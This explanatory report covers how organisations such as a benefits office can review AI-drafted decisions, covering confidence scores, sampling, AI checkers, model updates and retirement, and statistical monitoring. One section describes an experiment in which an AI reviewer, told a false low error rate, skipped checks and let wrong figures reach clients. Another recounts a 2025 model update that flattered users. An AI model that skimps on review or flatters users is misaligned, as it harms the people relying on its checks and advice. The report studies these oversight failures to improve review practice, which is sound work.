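The classifier also lost much of its value on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, where the model was right 65% of the time, accuracy above the original threshold fell from 95% to 88%. Even after the researchers reset the threshold using the new answers, only 21% of answers could skip review. A deployer that rents its model usually can't read the internal state. The alternatives that used only the text let at most 23% of answers skip review on familiar material and less than 1% on the new sets.

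Other studies also suggest that scoring can help decide what to check, but that scoring rules and thresholds may not carry over to new settings. *VERDI* (2026) scored the verdicts of AI judges. Sending 17% to 23% of the verdicts to people caught 71% to 88% of the errors, but scoring rules fitted to one subject mostly worked poorly on others. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) used confidence to decide when a model should look up documents, and found that the same threshold led to very different numbers of lookups in different model families. Yorke's fixed threshold also flagged very different shares of labels when only the set-up changed.

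An office therefore has to reset the threshold whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of claims changes. It takes a few hundred recent drafts, has staff decide those claims carefully, sorts the drafts by score, and finds the lowest score above which enough of them are right. It then tests the threshold on other drafts, because a threshold can work well on the sample used to set it and less well elsewhere. One of Alves and Vermeersch's text-only methods, set for 97% accuracy, reached 94.2% on answers outside the sample.

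A score can also rate the case instead of the AI's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening in which software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%.

### What a sample can and can't do

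Random sampling stops few errors, as the table shows, but it reveals the error rate among drafts that nobody would otherwise read, including those to which the AI gave high confidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure. If 5% of items fail, 14 audits give an even chance, 45 give a 90% chance and 90 give a 99% chance. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they catch only 60%, a 90% chance requires 76 audits.

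Showing that review is unnecessary takes longer. In the earlier cost example, review was no longer worth its cost once the AI's error rate fell below about 2.2%. By the rule that Lijo uses, an office needs roughly 3 ÷ 0.022, or about 135, audited drafts without an error before it can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below that level. An AI with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test only about one time in four, so the office would often keep reviewing drafts unnecessarily. The count also restarts after a version change.

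Sampling within a single long document has its own trap. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks b of a document's n claims, chosen at random, and passes it if all of them are true. If an unreliable document contains f false claims, the chance that it passes is

q = [(n − f) choose b] ÷ [n choose b]

where "n choose b" is the number of ways to pick b claims out of n. If a share p of documents are fully reliable, the chance that a document which passed is reliable is

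p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × q]

Suppose half of all documents are reliable and each of the others has two false claims. If a reviewer checks 5 of a document's 10 claims and it passes, they can be 82% sure it is reliable. If the AI writes 80 claims and the reviewer still checks 5, that falls to 53%, barely above the 50% before any check. Getting back to 80% would take 40 checks. An office can avoid this by having the AI write shorter drafts, which takes no extra staff time.

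### Asking for the person's view first

Caseworkers could also decide a claim, or at least note its main facts, before seeing the AI's draft. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to limit anchoring, and the nursing research supports the principle. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* advises the second nurse to check the prepared dose against the original order without seeing the first nurse's check.

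The drawback is the time it takes. In the cost example, an unaided decision took a caseworker three times as long as a review, or nine minutes instead of three. Doing this for all 1,000 claims would take 150 hours, not counting the time to compare the two decisions, and would remove most of the reason for using AI. Doing it for only the hardest tenth of claims would take 15 hours. It also isn't a complete remedy, since the experts in Dong and colleagues' study gave their own ratings first and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

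Some of that loss may come from asking one person to settle the disagreement. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result. Any scan the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. Under the same rule, the benefits office would send a claim to a colleague whenever the caseworker and the AI disagreed.

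### An AI as the checker

A second AI can read every draft for a few cents, so it can help when there are too few human reviewers. It is less useful the more it misses the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft and the people who check it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap by having AI judges choose the better of two answers. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much evidence as

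n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent judges. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, that is about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies overlapped about as much as three models from Google, so changing supplier may not help much. Pairing leading models with smaller open ones did add independent evidence, though the three leading models still had the best majority vote. A different design doesn't guarantee different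 errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a system built only for making decisions and found that they made errors in the same places.

Tests that ask for a list of errors give a better picture than tests that ask for a verdict. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers, by changing some passages and deleting others, and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors, so the gain came from using different systems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), six reviewing systems also caught partly different sets of planted errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. If two checkers who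 each catch 60% of errors were correlated to that degree, they would both miss between 10 and 15 of the office's 50 errors, compared with 8 if they were independent.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a more pessimistic finding: three AI reviewers of the same paper tended to raise much the same criticisms. This and the more optimistic finding can both be true, since systems may agree on the obvious points and differ on the rest. How the reviews are combined also matters. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, whereas a majority vote can discard a correct objection that only one system raised.

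Counting every objection means that someone also has to review the false alarms, and Litvak didn't check how many of the systems' comments were false alarms. The 11 set-ups together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. At three minutes each, reviewing one paper's comments would take a person about 18 hours, although many were duplicates and some probably pointed to real flaws in the original papers.

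All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The failure with the highest risk number at the benefits office is also an omission, a doctor's note missing from the draft. The office's checker has an advantage because it can compare the draft with the file, while Litvak's systems saw only the altered paper. But Litvak cites research in which models were bad at spotting deleted passages even when given both versions.

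An office can make an AI checker more useful by giving it something other than the draft to check against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate specification, an AI reviewing AI-written code can only check the code against itself. For a benefits decision, the claim file and the rules serve as the specification. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that reviewing in a fresh session works better than having the same session review its work twice, but it didn't establish that a fresh session beats a single self-review. An AI checker's results also vary from run to run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one language model graded 82 items twice and gave 71 of them the same grade both times.

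### When the checker trusts the AI too much

An AI checker can also put in less effort than the work needs. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, each with nine figures about three companies. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

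The reviewer followed that arithmetic almost exactly. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from one to the other close to the break-even rate. Lijo then planted errors in 30% of the briefs and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. It made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and none in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from errors.

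The reviewing model was as skilled as before, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed one. On the information it had, skipping the check was the right choice, because a 3% error rate meant an expected loss of 18 minutes and checking took 27. Warning the model to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the record unverified and then checked nothing.

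Lijo tested only one model, with its costs written into its instructions, and no people. But offices do tell human and AI checkers how accurate a system is, often with a figure from an older version or the supplier. It would be safer to leave the figure out of an AI checker's instructions and set a minimum number of lookups by rule. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored error detection, but warning about it did not.

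### Should output be capped?

Naito argues that no mix of better tools and more staff can keep up indefinitely, and that institutions should cap the work they admit to review. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

At the benefits office, checking every draft would take 50 hours a day (V × L). Five caseworkers reading for six hours each provide 30 hours (C), enough to check 600 drafts.

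The case for a cap rests on growth rates. If the load grows by a fixed percentage g each year, C stays the same, and the load is now W, the load reaches C after

t = ln(C ÷ W) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. Because extra capacity enters only through a logarithm, it buys little time. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the overload by 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps much more.

Naito would therefore estimate each submission's reviewing load from things that software can count, such as pages and references, and limit the total hours that reviewers spend. Anyone who wanted to submit more or longer work than the allowance would have to spend their own time to do so, for example by waiting in person. Nobody would judge the content at this stage, because an AI could get it wrong and a person would use up the limited reviewing hours.

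The proposal covers only fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit this description. The benefits office fits it only in part. Its AI writes one draft per claim, so drafts can't increase faster than claims, but appeals could if claimants used AI to write them.

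Sampling is the best reply to the general claim. The number of audits needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on volume, so about 300 clean audits show that the rate is below 1% whether the AI produces 1,000 letters or 100,000. Naito objects to using AI to verify AI because somebody must verify the verifier, but staff can do that by sampling too. However, sampling doesn't stop individual errors. At a 1% error rate, 100,000 letters include 1,000 wrong ones, and Naito points out that tripling the volume while halving the error rate still raises the number of failures by half. The claim holds where a single error can do irreversible harm, but is much weaker where an office can correct mistakes afterwards.

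Automated checks weaken it further, because software can verify citations, dates and sums without using reviewer time. Naito counts this as a one-off reduction that only delays the overload. But by the same formula, removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years at 30% annual growth, which gives an office a long time to adapt.

No institution has tried the full design. In simulations, it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. That advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to get round the page-and-reference score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. Simple limits on the number of submissions per person held up better.

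If the benefits office capped drafts at 600 a day, 400 claimants would be left waiting after one day and 8,000 after 20 working days. It could instead divide its 30 hours of daily checking among all 300 refusals (15 hours), the 200 grants with the lowest confidence scores (10 hours) and a random 100 of the other grants (5 hours). If the low-scoring grants include 80% of the wrong grants, about 23 errors get through each day, close to the 20 that would get through full review. If the scores don't help predict errors, about 32 get through. Caseworkers can use the random sample to tell these cases apart, since over a five-day week they would find about 4 errors in it in the first case and about 15 in the second.

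## What happens to a team when its AI is updated?

Caseworkers who check drafts rely on knowing where the AI goes wrong, and a new version can make that knowledge out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that people can do worse with an AI after an update that makes it more accurate.

Their example is a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge, and so who should get a place in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and makes wrong decisions about some of them, because her mental model (her working idea of when the AI can be trusted) still fits the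 old version.

A compatible update avoids this problem by staying right wherever the old version was right. In practice the doctor only needs it to stay right on the cases where she trusts the AI, but a developer can't see into each user's mental model. Bansal and colleagues therefore score an update on all cases:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

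A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. A score of 0.9 means the new version gets wrong a tenth of the answers the old version got right.

### The box-sorting game

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game with online workers. In each of 150 rounds, a worker saw a box on a simulated assembly line and an AI's advice on whether it was defective. The worker earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for inspecting the box instead. The AI was right for 80% of the boxes, and workers could learn from experience which kinds it got wrong. At round 75, some workers received an AI that was right for 85%.

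Workers benefited from the improved AI when it was compatible with the old one. Workers whose new AI was equally accurate but incompatible did worse than those whose AI had not changed.

The payoffs show how this can happen. Advice that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing to a worker who always accepts it (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so all the profit comes from knowing when to refuse. The table shows the most extreme case, a worker who knows exactly which boxes the old AI gets wrong and inspects those by hand:

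| AI version | Accuracy | Compatibility | Cents per round with old habits | Cents per round after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | – | 3.2 | – |
| Update that errs only on boxes the old version got wrong | 85% | 1.00 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Update that errs only on boxes the old version got right | 85% | 0.81 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

A compatibility of 0.81 may sound high, but here it wipes out almost all of the worker's earnings until they learn the new pattern.

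Less predictable errors also made it harder for people to learn when the AI would be wrong. Under the same payoffs, a team whose AI is right 85% of the time but makes errors at random earns at most 1 cent a round, because nobody can tell which advice to reject. A team using the less accurate AI with predictable errors can earn 3.2 cents, which strengthens the case for choosing systems with predictable weaknesses.

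The effect could be larger or smaller in an office than in the game. The researchers designed the AI's errors, and the workers saw the result of each choice immediately. Caseworkers rarely do, so relearning could take them much longer. But they can also read a draft's reasons and compare them with the file, which gives them a chance to spot a new kind of error.

### Training a compatible update

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They used simple classifiers to predict whether defendants would reoffend, borrowers would default and hospital patients would die. Retraining on more data improved the classifiers overall but introduced errors on many cases the old versions had got right. Compatibility fell as low as 0.40 on predicting deaths, meaning the new version got wrong six in ten of the cases the old version had got right.

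If the new version had given at least as many right answers as the old one, a score of 0.40 would be possible only if the old version had been right at most 62.5% of the time. But the researchers judged performance by how well a classifier ranks cases by risk, which can improve while its yes-or-no answers get worse.

Their remedy is an extra penalty during training. A classifier learns by reducing a loss, L, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The researchers add a second term:

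total loss = L + λ × D

D equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others, and λ sets the weight of D. With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right is penalised twice as much as any other error. A higher λ makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate. According to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary by members of the team, developers could gain some compatibility over the first half of the range with almost no loss of accuracy.

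*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gave extra weight to the kinds of case a particular user handles, since a skin specialist who mostly sees moles on faces is little affected if an updated model gets worse at other cases. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user. The method works only if the user's future cases resemble the past ones.

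Only the organisation that trains the model can use these methods. Colorado's agency had its own model and could have tried them, but an office that rents a model can only test the versions its provider sends.

### New language models also break old cases

Since 2024, studies of language models have mostly tested parts of this argument separately, such as whether new versions fail on cases that earlier versions handled and whether people adjust. The evidence for such failures is strong. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question 50 times per model to separate real changes from run-to-run variation. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the change in success rate was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points.

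| Update | Type of question | Change in average score, in points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
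| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model more reliable on some questions and less reliable on others. GPT-5.5's average for instruction-following rose slightly, but the model became less reliable on one question in twelve, which a buyer who looked only at the average would have missed. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so the shares of tasks that improve or worsen would probably be smaller in routine office work.

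Part of the loss came from format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on following instructions exactly, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring ignored surface differences in layout. A caseworker might never notice a change in layout, but it could break software that extracts the decision from a draft and puts it into a letter.

Skipping a version can spare staff some of these changes. In mathematics, results changed reliably on 23% of questions in the first update and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the second update reversed some of the changes from the first.

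Smaller studies also found that updates can introduce new errors while improving overall performance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that an update to Meta's Llama 3 raised the average score by 1.6 points. Among the questions that were neither too easy nor too hard to show a change, 34% improved and 28% got worse. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of new errors above 60% in some updates, and more new errors when the overall gain was smaller. It also describes a small add-on to the new model, trained for compatibility, that reduced new errors while keeping most of the gain.

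### Fixed versions and their retirement dates

An office can limit surprises by asking the provider for a fixed, dated version of the model instead of the newest one. The office can then choose when to change, but only until the provider retires that version. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares how much notice providers promise. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for its public models. OpenAI gives at least six months for established models but as little as two weeks for previews. Google publishes the earliest date it might shut down a model, but can change that date.

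Many users miss these shutdown dates. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models, and estimates that 82% of them came after the shutdown. The typical change came 39 days late. Late changes were less common after longer notice. They made up 89% of changes after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, and 13% after a one-year notice from OpenAI.

These figures overstate the harm, because some of the software was probably not in use. In a sample that two people read closely, 40% of the late changes repaired something broken and 45% showed no sign of a breakdown. Public code may also be less well maintained than a government system. Failures could be hard to see because the software hid the error, as in about 8% of the sampled changes. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A benefits system that turned a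 failed request into a blank list of missing documents could mislead a caseworker in the same way.

Software that could already switch between models needed smaller repairs after a retirement, but the repairs came just as late. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement were as likely as others to miss the next one. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in the code with the providers' retirement lists and raises an alarm before a model is retired. The office also needs to name someone to act on the alarm.

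*AI Assurance* (2026) advises treating a change of model as a full release, with its own testing and approval. One request may pass through several prompts, for example to classify a claim, search the rules and draft the letter. Each prompt needs retesting because the new model may interpret it differently.

### Scoring old cases one by one

The office needs a set of past claims whose decisions experienced staff have checked, so that it can run them through every new version. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026) recommends a similar test for cancer laboratories, which would run a small local "challenge set" before an AI goes into use and after major changes. That set covers the usual differences in staining, section thickness and scanners. The benefits office's set should include the claims that are hardest to get right, such as those with medical evidence or disputed dismissals.

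Suppose the set has 400 claims, and the office counts only whether the decision to grant or refuse is right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 340 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 28 | 12 |

Of 400 claims, the old version gets 360 right (90%) and the new one gets 368 right (92%). The new version is also right on 340 of the 360 claims that the old one got right, so compatibility is 340 ÷ 360, or 0.94. The other 20, which only the new version gets wrong, could mislead staff who are used to the old one.

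Suppose caseworkers catch 60% of the errors they have learned to expect, but only 20% of errors in claims where the old version was reliable. For every 1,000 drafts:

| Situation | AI errors | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 40 |
| New version, before staff adjust | 80 | 52 |
| New version, after staff adjust | 80 | 32 |

An office that switches to the better AI sends more wrong letters at first, unless staff catch at least 44% of the AI's new errors. If the office handles 1,000 claims a day and staff take 20 working days to adjust, it sends 240 extra wrong letters in that time and needs another 30 working days at the lower rate to make up for them. An office that changed its AI every ten weeks would therefore gain nothing, even if each version was better than the last. The catch rates are invented, and the result would be very different if staff adjusted in a few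 days, so it is worth measuring how long they take.

An AI's answers can vary from run to run, so a single comparison of two versions can be misleading. For each question, Xu and Wu picked one answer per model at random and looked for questions where the answer had gone from right to wrong. This found only 87 of the 202 cases in which a question had reliably become worse, and half of the changes it flagged were not reliable losses. The office should run each claim several times on both versions, starting with the claims where the versions seem to differ.

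Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how Verint, a customer-service software company, chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku. The system answers questions from call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its makers tried 11 candidates in stages:

1. They dropped two models that couldn't keep to the required output format.
2. They compared the rest with the old model on correct answers and on how often each one answered "I don't know".
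3. They dropped three models that they couldn't show to be more accurate than the old one, and another that was too slow.
4. They checked the style of the remaining answers, then chose by price and by the regions where each model was available.

People couldn't grade every answer, so Casey and colleagues used an AI grader and had three people check 146 answers. On the company's own questions, the grader accepted about 90% of right answers but also 38% of wrong ones, which made the models look more alike than they were. With those error rates, a 5-point gap in the grader's scores means a real gap of about 9 points. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which let them reuse a small set of human grades for every candidate model.

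The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was about 10 points more accurate than the old model on the company's questions. It also answered "I don't know" 3% of the time instead of 12%. Call-centre staff who had learned that the system says "I don't know" when it is unsure would now see more answers and fewer warnings. Casey and colleagues compared overall rates, so their published results don't show which questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong.

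Rewriting the prompt for the new model brought no clear improvement in one set of tests. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a more demanding case at the software company Tursio, which found the tasks that failed on the new version, rewrote their prompts and retested until everything passed. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. Even that would take up a good part of a 60-day notice.

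### Running the new version silently, then in stages

Old claims can't show how a new version handles this month's cases, so the office can send each live claim to both versions for a few weeks, show caseworkers only the old version's draft, and have someone read the claims on which the two disagree. With the figures above, the versions would disagree on 12% of claims, or 120 a day, which would take six hours to read at three minutes each. Running the old version twice on some claims would show how much of the disagreement is run-to-run variation. The comparison can't reveal the 3% of claims that both versions get wrong.

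A staged release gives the new version to a small part of the office first. Moving one team at a time lets each caseworker deal with a single version. If a tenth of all claims went to the new version instead, each caseworker would have to learn two patterns of error at once, without always knowing which applied.

A small stage can only reveal large faults. To have an 80% chance of telling an escaped error rate of 4% from one of 5.2%, the quality team would have to recheck nearly 4,800 claims from each version. The stage will reveal broken letters and confused staff, but the office has to rely on the test set and the silent run to find subtler losses.

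### Telling staff and retraining them

Release notes for staff should show where the new version behaves differently, and some examples work better than others. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 online participants correct the moves of an AI agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each update, most participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers told them that an update could make the agent worse.

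When the update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for participants who saw a board picked to show the greatest difference in score. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking staff whether they liked the release notes wouldn't show whether the notes worked. The study used a game with balls, which is very different from handling benefits claims, but the method carries over easily. It would mean showing caseworkers the 20 claims that only the new version gets wrong, along with a few of the 28 that it now gets right.

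Reading about a change may not be enough for caseworkers to adjust how much they rely on the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people matched their reliance on a language model to its quality when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, they tended to trust it from the start. Even with feedback, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. The office should therefore include claims with known answers in a retraining period and promptly tell caseworkers whether they were right to accept each draft. During this period, it could also review more drafts than usual, especially for the kinds of claim the update affected.

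Staff who write their own prompts may also have to relearn how to phrase them. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) is a study of the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had become consistent, but they began to vary it again with the new model, much as beginners do. These users had chosen to try GPT-4, whereas OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, and many users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well.

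### Two incidents at the providers

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI had run the kinds of check described above. The update did well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. An office could make the same mistake if it released a new version because caseworkers rated its drafts highly. A caseworker who suggests that a claimant was probably at fault would give high marks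 to a draft that agrees. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test and user results are good.

Anthropic's September 2025 report describes how three server faults made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September, although the company had not set out to change the models. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of use. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's own tests didn't catch the decline, partly because the model often recovered from single mistakes.

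Pinning the model version would not have protected a deployer from those faults, because the model's name stayed the same. Release notes would not have helped either, since the provider didn't know about the change. The deployer would have had to detect it by measuring the AI's output.

### A route back

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it still had the previous version. A deployer can do the same only until the provider retires the old model, so it should switch early in the notice period, while both versions are still available. If the office switches on the last day and the new model causes problems, its only fallback is to have caseworkers decide claims without AI.

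Returning to the old version is also an update. In the 400-claim example, the new version broke 20 claims and fixed 28, so going back would break 28 and fix 20. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found this pattern in models that judge whether a document answers a search query, where reverting a successful upgrade could break many more cases than the upgrade had. Staff who had adjusted to the new version would also have to readjust. An office should therefore decide before the release what would justify going back, such as a certain number of wrong refusals in the first week.

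An office could also keep both versions and send only the risky claims to the old one, but this may gain little. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with small open models, sending the old version the 10% of requests that the update seemed most likely to break. The best signal for spotting such requests differed between tasks and between updates. The old version also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right, so only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an office would probably do worse.

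### Advance change plans

US regulators have a formal version of this process for medical devices. A maker normally needs fresh clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device, which suits AI software badly because its makers want to retrain it often. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device, and can then make the changes it covers without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI software, issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

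- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on scans from a new type of scanner
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks

The device must keep its intended use, and the maker has to tell users about changes. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan.

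A benefits office could write a similar plan. It might let the team that runs the AI adopt any new version that makes no new errors on the 50 most serious test claims and scores at least 0.95 on compatibility. Any other version would need a senior manager's approval, including the one in the 400-claim example, which was more accurate but scored 0.94. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the old version is about to be retired.

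In the medical model, whoever writes the plan also controls the changes. A device maker decides when to retrain its software, but an office that rents a general-purpose model can't stop the provider from retiring it. The office's plan therefore has to cover what to do if no available version passes. The office could move to another provider, have caseworkers take back the affected step, or accept the new version and review every draft until staff have adjusted. Bansal and colleagues' results also suggest that, before everyone starts using a new version, the office should measure how many of its errors a few caseworkers catch.

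## How can an organisation detect that the AI's output has changed?

Tests run before a release can't detect later changes, such as the server faults at Anthropic, so the benefits office also has to monitor the results of its daily work. Those results vary even when the AI hasn't changed, so staff need a way to tell an ordinary bad week from a real change.

Factories also need to detect when their output has changed. In the 1920s, the physicist Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed statistical process control, which separates the ordinary variation of a stable process from variation that has a particular cause. Without this distinction, a team may waste time investigating every bad week and "fix" something that was working, or investigate none and miss a real change.

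### The control chart

Suppose the office decides 5,000 claims a week, the quality team rechecks a random 200 of them, and in normal weeks 4% of the letters are wrong. The team will find 8 errors on average, but some weeks it will find 5 and others 12. The standard deviation measures this scatter:

standard deviation = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n] = √[0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200] = 1.39 percentage points

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of claims checked. A control chart plots each week's error rate and has a limit three standard deviations above normal:

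upper limit = 4% + 3 × 1.39 = 8.2%

The chart therefore raises an alarm when the team finds 17 or more errors. If nothing has changed, that happens about once in 330 weeks. The lower limit would be below zero, so this chart can't show an improvement.

The same limit makes the chart slow to reveal moderate changes. If the true error rate rises to 6%, the team finds an average of 12 errors a week, and the chance of finding the 17 or more needed for an alarm is 9.5%. The alarm takes an average of 10.6 weeks to come, and during that time the office sends 100 extra wrong letters a week, or more than 1,000 in all.

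### Adding up small differences

The control chart is slow because it judges each week on its own. Three weeks with 13 errors each are much stronger evidence of a change than one, but the chart treats each of them as unremarkable. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S(t) = the larger of 0 and [S(t − 1) + x(t) − k]

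S(t) is the total after week t, x(t) is that week's number of errors, and k is a reference value. The usual choice for k is about halfway between the normal count and the count the office wants to detect, so here it is 10. In a normal week the team finds about 8 errors, which pulls the total back towards zero. At a 6% error rate it finds about 12, and the total climbs by about 2 a week. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level, h. In this invented run of ten weeks, h is 10 and the true error rate rises from 4% to 6% after week 5:

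| Week | Errors in 200 claims | Error rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 5.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 5.5% | 1 |
| 7 | 14 | 7.0% | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 4.5% | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 6.5% | 7 |
| 10 | 15 | 7.5% | 12 (alarm) |

No single week reaches the control chart's 8.2% limit, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in the fifth week after the change. The next table gives the averages for both charts, each with a cautious and a sensitive setting:

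| Chart | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, alarm at 17 errors | 330 | 10.6 |
| CUSUM, alarm at a total of 10 | 400 | 5.5 |
| Control chart, alarm at 14 errors | 32 | 3.2 |
| CUSUM, alarm at a total of 5 | 38 | 3.0 |

At the cautious settings, the CUSUM detects the rise in about half the time the control chart takes and gives slightly fewer false alarms. At the sensitive settings, the two perform almost equally well. The control chart is better at catching large jumps. If the error rate rose to 10%, it would raise an alarm in the first week about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for the cautious CUSUM. An office can run both because they use the same counts.

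On a single chart, a more sensitive setting seems well worth its false alarms. Lowering the CUSUM's alarm level from 10 to 5 detects the rise 2.5 weeks sooner and prevents about 250 wrong letters, which saves $75,000 at the invented cost of $300 per letter used earlier. The office would have a false alarm about every nine months, and each would cost $3,200 if it took 40 staff hours to investigate at $80 an hour.

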